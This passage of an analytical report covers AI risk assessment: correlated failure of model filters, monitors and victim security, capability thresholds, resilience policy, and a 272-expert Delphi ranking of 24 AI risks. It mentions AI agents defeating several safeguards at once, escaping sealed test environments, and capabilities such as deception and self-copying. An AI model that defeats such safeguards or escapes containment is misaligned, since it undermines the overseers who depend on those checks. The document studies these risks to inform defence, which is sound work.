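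Adding detail can also make a disaster look less likely than it is. Ten steps that each seem 80% likely have a combined probability of 11%. That figure may be correct for one specific sequence, but an attacker who fails at one step can often try another route. Assessors who estimate only the one they thought of will underestimate the total risk.

As in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the separate steps at least show where A and B disagree. If a realistic test established how often such attacks get past a grid operator's security, the gap between their estimates would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold.

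### One system against several safeguards

Suppose three safeguards must all fail before an AI agent can cause a disaster: a filter on the model, a program that monitors it and the victim's own security. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that in one case in ten the agent is skilled enough to defeat each safeguard 80% of the time, and that otherwise each safeguard fails only about 2% of the time. Each still fails about 10% of the time on average, but all three fail together about 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), roughly 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference.

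Nuclear engineers face a milder form of this problem. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators, which were supposed to cover for one another if any failed. Engineers can look for shared causes of failure, such as placing generators in the same basement. A capable AI agent is harder to plan for because it can search for a weakness the safeguards share and try again after it fails.

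*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models of AI risk assume the steps are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Assessors could estimate how strongly each pair of steps is related, but five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45. There is almost no data on these relationships, so a more realistic calculation may contain more guesses.

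Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how one step affects the next, and suggest more formal diagrams of cause and effect for complicated cases. An assessor with little time could instead calculate the total twice, once assuming the safeguards are independent and once assuming a single agent defeats most of them. In the example, the results would be 0.1% and a few per cent. If a precaution is worthwhile at both figures, the assessor doesn't need to know exactly how the safeguards are related.

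### What specialists have not settled

Jackson and colleagues base their list of open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts. The list covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. European rules already call on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but specialists don't agree on what that is.

Much of the difficulty comes from gaps in the data. Tests of AI models show whether an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records often leave out whether AI was involved. It will also become harder to compare attacks that use AI with those that don't, because attackers increasingly use it for ordinary tasks. Experts can fill some gaps, but few know both AI and the field at risk. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to play the part of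 experts. This is cheap, but it uses AI to judge the danger of AI, and nobody has shown that the answers are accurate.

The models of risk also tend to be static. They describe one likely attack on one set of defences, while real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. And because the models include only the scenarios somebody thought of, many give only a lower limit on the total risk. A lower limit can help a government choose between two precautions, but it can't support a claim that a system is safe.

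The most basic problem is that models of AI catastrophe can't be checked against past outcomes, as flood models can, because there are none on record and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can still check whether a small change in one uncertain assumption overturns a model's conclusion. They can also test individual steps, such as how often an AI agent escapes from a sealed test environment. A model could pass both checks and still omit the most important pathway to catastrophe.

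The experts largely agreed that several imperfect models would be better than one. Weather forecasters already combine models. Suppose one model puts the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks at $10 million and another puts it at $1 billion. Neither figure is much use for setting an insurance premium, but if both models rank faster software repairs above staff training, a company has a reason to spend on repairs first. That reason is weaker if the same few experts supplied the guesses for both models.

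*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026), an Oxford-led review, covers the whole process from planning to risk reduction. It separates problems that science hasn't solved from conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk management, and from failures to apply methods that everyone accepts. Each calls for a different response. Research might show how to estimate the chance that safeguards fail together, but it would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI already had a monitoring system but wasn't running it on the tests concerned.

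### Capability thresholds

Developers and governments can decide in advance what they will do if AI reaches a certain ability, so they don't have to estimate when that will happen. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published rules with thresholds for abilities such as hacking and helping people make biological weapons.

A threshold depends on the quality of the test used to apply it. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" also leave room for argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold. And a model can improve a great deal between tests. If the length of task it can complete doubles every four months and the developer tests it every six, that length can grow almost threefold from one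 test to the next, so the warning level should be no more than about a third of the dangerous level.

Jackson and colleagues add that an ability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. A hacking model is much more dangerous if criminals can use it and hospitals haven't fixed their software. A threshold based only on ability doesn't account for these conditions, so crossing it is a better reason to reassess the risk than to assume it has reached a particular size. The biorisk forecasters' conditional estimate could have been used this way, with a new survey due as soon as AI passed the virology test.

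Companies can also change their own commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

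One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so that is also when a pledge to pause would matter most. If three companies were level and all adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause, even if all three thought their safeguards inadequate.

A promise to reassess is easier to keep than a promise to pause because reassessing is far less burdensome. Public agencies can make such promises themselves, without relying on AI companies to enforce their own rules. For example, a bank supervisor could promise to revise its attack scenarios within a month of any model breaking into a test network with active defenders. Neither an AI company nor a shift in industry attitudes could remove that deadline.

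### Resilience before prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. Companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit much from a new technology, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prioritise resilience over restricting powerful models. They argue that defences should be spread across society, because keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

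The employment figures to mid-2026 fit this account of slow change better than they fit predictions of mass unemployment. The account fits cyber attacks less well, so slow adoption protects people from only some effects of AI. A bank may need years to redesign its work around AI, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, whose predicted dates for AGI are among the earliest. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed a strong form of AGI soon. They also agreed on several policies, including more transparency from AI companies and more government capacity to monitor them. People with very different estimates of *p* can therefore support some of the same precautions.

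A government that wants to become more resilient needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things for each country:

- *vulnerability*, or the conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health
- *coping capacity*, or the means of responding at once, such as medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install software repairs
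- *adaptive capacity*, or longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and screening orders for custom DNA

They tried the method on Australia and found that the country might need better medical stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous biological and chemical materials, and stronger government cybersecurity. They didn't give it an overall score, because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Public data were useful for health but much less so for cybersecurity.

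Such measures can also mislead. Gandhi and colleagues drew on the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States and Britain as the best-prepared countries in the world. Both then suffered high death rates from Covid-19. Stockpiles and written plans are easier to measure than the speed of a government's decisions or people's willingness to follow advice. Exercises like RAND's can test some of what an index misses.

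Brian Jackson of RAND makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in systems so complex and closely connected that nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular cost. He argues that countries should compete for the benefit that remains after subtracting that cost.

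Suppose advanced AI brings a country benefits worth 10 points a year. Country A adopts it at once and loses 5 points a year to accidents and misuse. Country B spends two years preparing and then loses only 2 points a year. After five years A is slightly ahead, by 25 points to 24, but after six years B leads by 32 to 30. The delay would be a mistake if A could use its early lead to dominate B permanently. Resilience can also substitute for prediction only with harms that society can recover from, which excludes extinction and a permanent takeover.

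### Acting before there is proof

Assessors who wait for strong evidence may not get it until a disaster happens, but acting on weak evidence may waste money or leave a country with bad rules that are hard to repeal. The better choice depends on how much harm an extra year of waiting would cause and how much assessors would learn in that time.

Suppose a government can spend $100 million on a precaution now, or wait a year for a study that will settle whether a danger is real. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Waiting therefore has a 90% chance of saving the $100 million, for an average saving of $90 million. If a year without the precaution would cost $2 billion should the danger be real, waiting also brings an average loss of $200 million, so the government should act now. If that year would cost only $500 million, the average loss is $50 million and the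 government should wait.

With AI, though, a study may not settle the question. By the time the results of the laboratory trial with novices came out, developers had already released stronger models. A government that insists on proof about current models could wait indefinitely. Governments can reduce the harm from acting too early by choosing measures that are easy to reverse, such as a rule that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

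Some measures are worth taking even if advanced AI never arrives. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the automation of AI research and the dangers they associate with it prove unlikely. They also want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting careful companies at a disadvantage or creating powers officials could misuse. Their list includes better incident reporting and technology that helps society recover from disruption.

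A "low-regret" label still needs checking, because people disagree about what they would regret. The list also includes extending America's lead over China, which could give more time to deal with risks. But the prospect of a lasting lead is also one of the main motives for a preventive attack, so spending money to extend it could do harm even if AI turns out less capable than expected.

The power grid in the earlier example shows how to apply the test. Suppose that training engineers to restart the grid by hand costs $20 million over five years and would prevent $30 million in losses from ordinary blackouts caused by storms and broken equipment. The operator should pay for the training however likely an AI attack is. Suppose also that a special system for shutting out AI intruders costs $20 million and would halve the damage from an AI attack, from $10 billion to $5 billion. The system is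 worth buying only if the chance of an attack over five years is above 0.4%. Assessor A puts the chance at 0.1% and Assessor B at 1.6%, so the operator needs a better estimate to decide on this purchase.

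## An expert ranking of 24 AI risks

A government that can't reassess every risk at once could start with the ones that specialists consider worst. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The core team works at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The results show what people who study AI risks worry about, but the experts' probabilities are much harder to use, mainly because "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes.

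### Three rounds of anonymous answers

The Delphi method combines expert opinions without a meeting. Experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see everyone else's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor has less influence over the group. Some disagreements disappear once experts realise they read a question differently. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

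The 24 risks come from a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from biased decisions and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so 34 people qualified to rate environmental harm and 163 to rate AI whose decisions nobody can explain.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

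| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
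| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech's online guide to the data. The researchers then worked out

mean severity = sum of (level × probability of that level)

An expert who gives the five levels 5%, 10%, 30%, 35% and 20% has a mean severity of 3.55.

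### The risks that came out on top

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

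"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm that people use AI to cause on purpose. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems.

The top five risks have nearly the same mean severity and their intervals overlap, so the order among them means little. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

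The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. The experts expected mitigations to help most with competitive dynamics, cutting the chance of catastrophe by more than half. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing law.

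The ranking also depends on the measure used. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a 17% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm under business as usual. That is higher than the figure for false information, yet environmental harm isn't in the top five. Mean severity gives little weight to the worst outcomes, because going from level 4 to level 5 adds one point, the same as going from level 1 to level 2. A risk certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible harm or a million deaths, although the second risk's expected death toll is thousands of times higher.

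The panel also rated 14 sectors of the economy. It judged three to be the most vulnerable: information (which includes broadcasting, telecoms and data processing), finance and insurance, and national security. Finance scored high for fraud and for attacks on AI systems, and health care for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels, restaurants, farms and factories scored lower because they use less AI. The experts thought AI users and the public were the most exposed, but that developers and governments had the most responsibility to act. One panellist objected to how others used the word "vulnerable", arguing that when someone attacks an AI system, the company running it is exposed to the attack, even if its customers suffer the damage.

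### Adding up the probabilities

If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years under business as usual, the expected number that do so is at least 1.8. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one turning catastrophic would be at least 85%. Even with mitigations, the expected number is about 1.5 if we count the five highest risks at their stated probabilities and the other 19 at 5% each.

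These totals overstate the number of separate disasters, because one event can count under several risks. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone start a pandemic, the deaths could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and governance failure. Competitive dynamics and governance failure make other harms more likely, so a catastrophe that counts under either will usually count under another risk too.

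However much the risks overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be below the highest single figure, 21.5%. For it to be that low, each catastrophe would have to count under more than eight of the 18 risks on average. Saeri and colleagues caution that they never asked experts to estimate this chance. Different people rated different risks, so no expert necessarily believes these totals.

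### What counts as a catastrophe

The threshold for financial loss partly explains the high figures. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial of the survey because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. At that rate, a risk does $50 billion of damage in five years and would only have to double to reach the new threshold. The researchers asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", without specifying whether the losses had to come from one event. One panellist doubted that modest precautions could keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Losses of that size would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

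A loss of $100 billion is also far less serious than a million deaths. US regulators typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to roughly 7,700 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds aren't equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

An emergency planner should therefore not read 21% as the chance that AI-assisted weapons will kill a million people. The biosecurity experts' conditional estimate of 1.5% a year for a human-caused epidemic comes to only about 7% over five years, even though it includes epidemics that kill as few as 100,000 people.

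The MIT AI Risk Initiative argues in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that under most established frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and require action. That is surely right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is $100 billion of losses spread over five years and the whole world economy. A repeat of the survey could ask about deaths and financial losses separately.

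Averages can also hide disagreement. If eight experts out of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 85%, the mean is 21% but the median is 5%. The published figures are means, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

The study has received little outside criticism so far, but Vasco Grilo raised an important problem in a comment on Slattery's forum post announcing it (2026). Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered harm from every source instead of only AI. If they would barely change, people may just be associating AI with dangers that already existed. A panellist had a similar difficulty deciding how many deaths to attribute to a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants,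 but the same patients might not get the alternative, an expensive blood test. An assessor who already has a baseline estimate needs to know how much AI adds to it, and the survey didn't ask for that.

### Who was on the panel, and when

Participants needed experience or publications in AI risk or governance, and some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who were more worried about AI may have been more willing to complete it. Experts also rated only their own specialties, and people often choose a specialty because they think the problem is serious. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the data or the analysis.

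A panel of other AI researchers would probably have given lower figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

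One question went to the whole panel, which reduces the effect of specialisation. Each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. These three also rank near the top for severity. But random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got only about twice that share. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question and 20th for severity.

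The study appeared in June 2026, but the experts gave their last answers in November 2025, so they did not know about Claude Mythos Preview, the attack on Hugging Face or the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber attacks. One panellist wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. The panel might now give higher figures for cyber attacks and for interacting AI agents. They also answered before the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, a result that might lower some estimates of biological risk. Repeating the survey with the same panel would show how much these events have changed their estimates.

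### An earlier panel that could not agree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally debated in mixed groups. They could win money for persuading others.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, and the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance. The gap was widest for AI, where the medians for extinction were about 3% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion made little difference.

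Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. The wording of questions can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Experts are probably less affected by this, but the Delphi panel also had to divide 100 points among five levels, which makes it awkward to express a chance as small as 1 in 10,000.

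By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

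The experts may still be wrong about extinction. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate there. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk, so the disagreement about extinction remains unresolved. Superforecasters have good reason to expect more capable AI than they did in 2022, but they can still doubt that it would kill everyone. The institute can score the next set of questions in 2030.

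The Delphi figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's, because a catastrophe meant 1 million deaths in the Delphi study and about 800 million in the tournament. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind for 2030 run from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also say their results agree with those on forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. That agreement is weak support, because a government might respond very differently to a 2% risk than to a 20% one.

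### Five criteria besides severity

To decide which risk estimates to revise first, a government needs to know how much each estimate could change, which even a perfect severity ranking would not show. Suppose two harms would each cost $10 billion. The government puts the probability of the first at 20%, which new evidence could raise to 22%, and the probability of the second at 1%, which could rise to 6%. Reassessment could add $200 million to the expected loss from the first harm and $500 million to that from the second, so the second deserves attention first, although it is much less likely.

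That example uses one criterion, *how far the estimate would move*. An assessor can compare the current figure with the highest and lowest figures that the new evidence could justify, then multiply the difference by the size of the loss. As in the power-grid example, a change in the estimate matters most if it would change a decision.

Four other criteria matter. If a country's shops came to depend on driverless lorries that all ran the same software, a fault could stop food deliveries everywhere at once.

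*How near the enabling capability is* means how soon AI will be able to do the specific task the harm requires, at a price people will pay. For the lorries, that task is driving safely in all weather without supervision. The transport ministry should track this ability rather than wait for human-level AI. If only a few companies have it, the ministry also needs to estimate how soon it will spread.

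The strength of evidence depends on its source. Untested arguments are the weakest, followed by expert opinion, which includes the Delphi ranking. A developer's own tests are usually better, independent tests and controlled trials better still, and records of real events best of all, if the events resemble the harm in question.

*How long defences take to build* determines when work must begin:

latest starting date = date the danger arrives − time needed to build the defence

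If the country will depend on driverless lorries by 2031, and it takes four years to train a reserve of human drivers, training must start in 2027. The ministry may have to decide before it has good evidence. If it could train the drivers in six months, it could wait until 2030 and learn more.

*Whether the harm can be reversed* is a separate question from how large it is. The Delphi scale counts both a $100 billion loss and permanent authoritarian rule as catastrophic, but a country can recover from the loss. It can also recover from a week without deliveries if people can still drive lorries, but the shortage could last much longer if the country has closed its driving schools and sold its old lorries. Permanent harms justify acting on weaker evidence, because nobody can correct a mistaken estimate afterwards.

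It makes more sense to use the five criteria for different decisions than to add up their scores, because in a total, excellent evidence about a mild, temporary harm could outweigh the permanence of a terrible one. How near the capability is and how long defences would take set a deadline. The amount the estimate could change shows how useful a reassessment would be. The strength of the evidence helps an assessor decide whether to revise the estimate now or pay for a study first. The less reversible the harm, the less proof a government should demand before it takes precautions.
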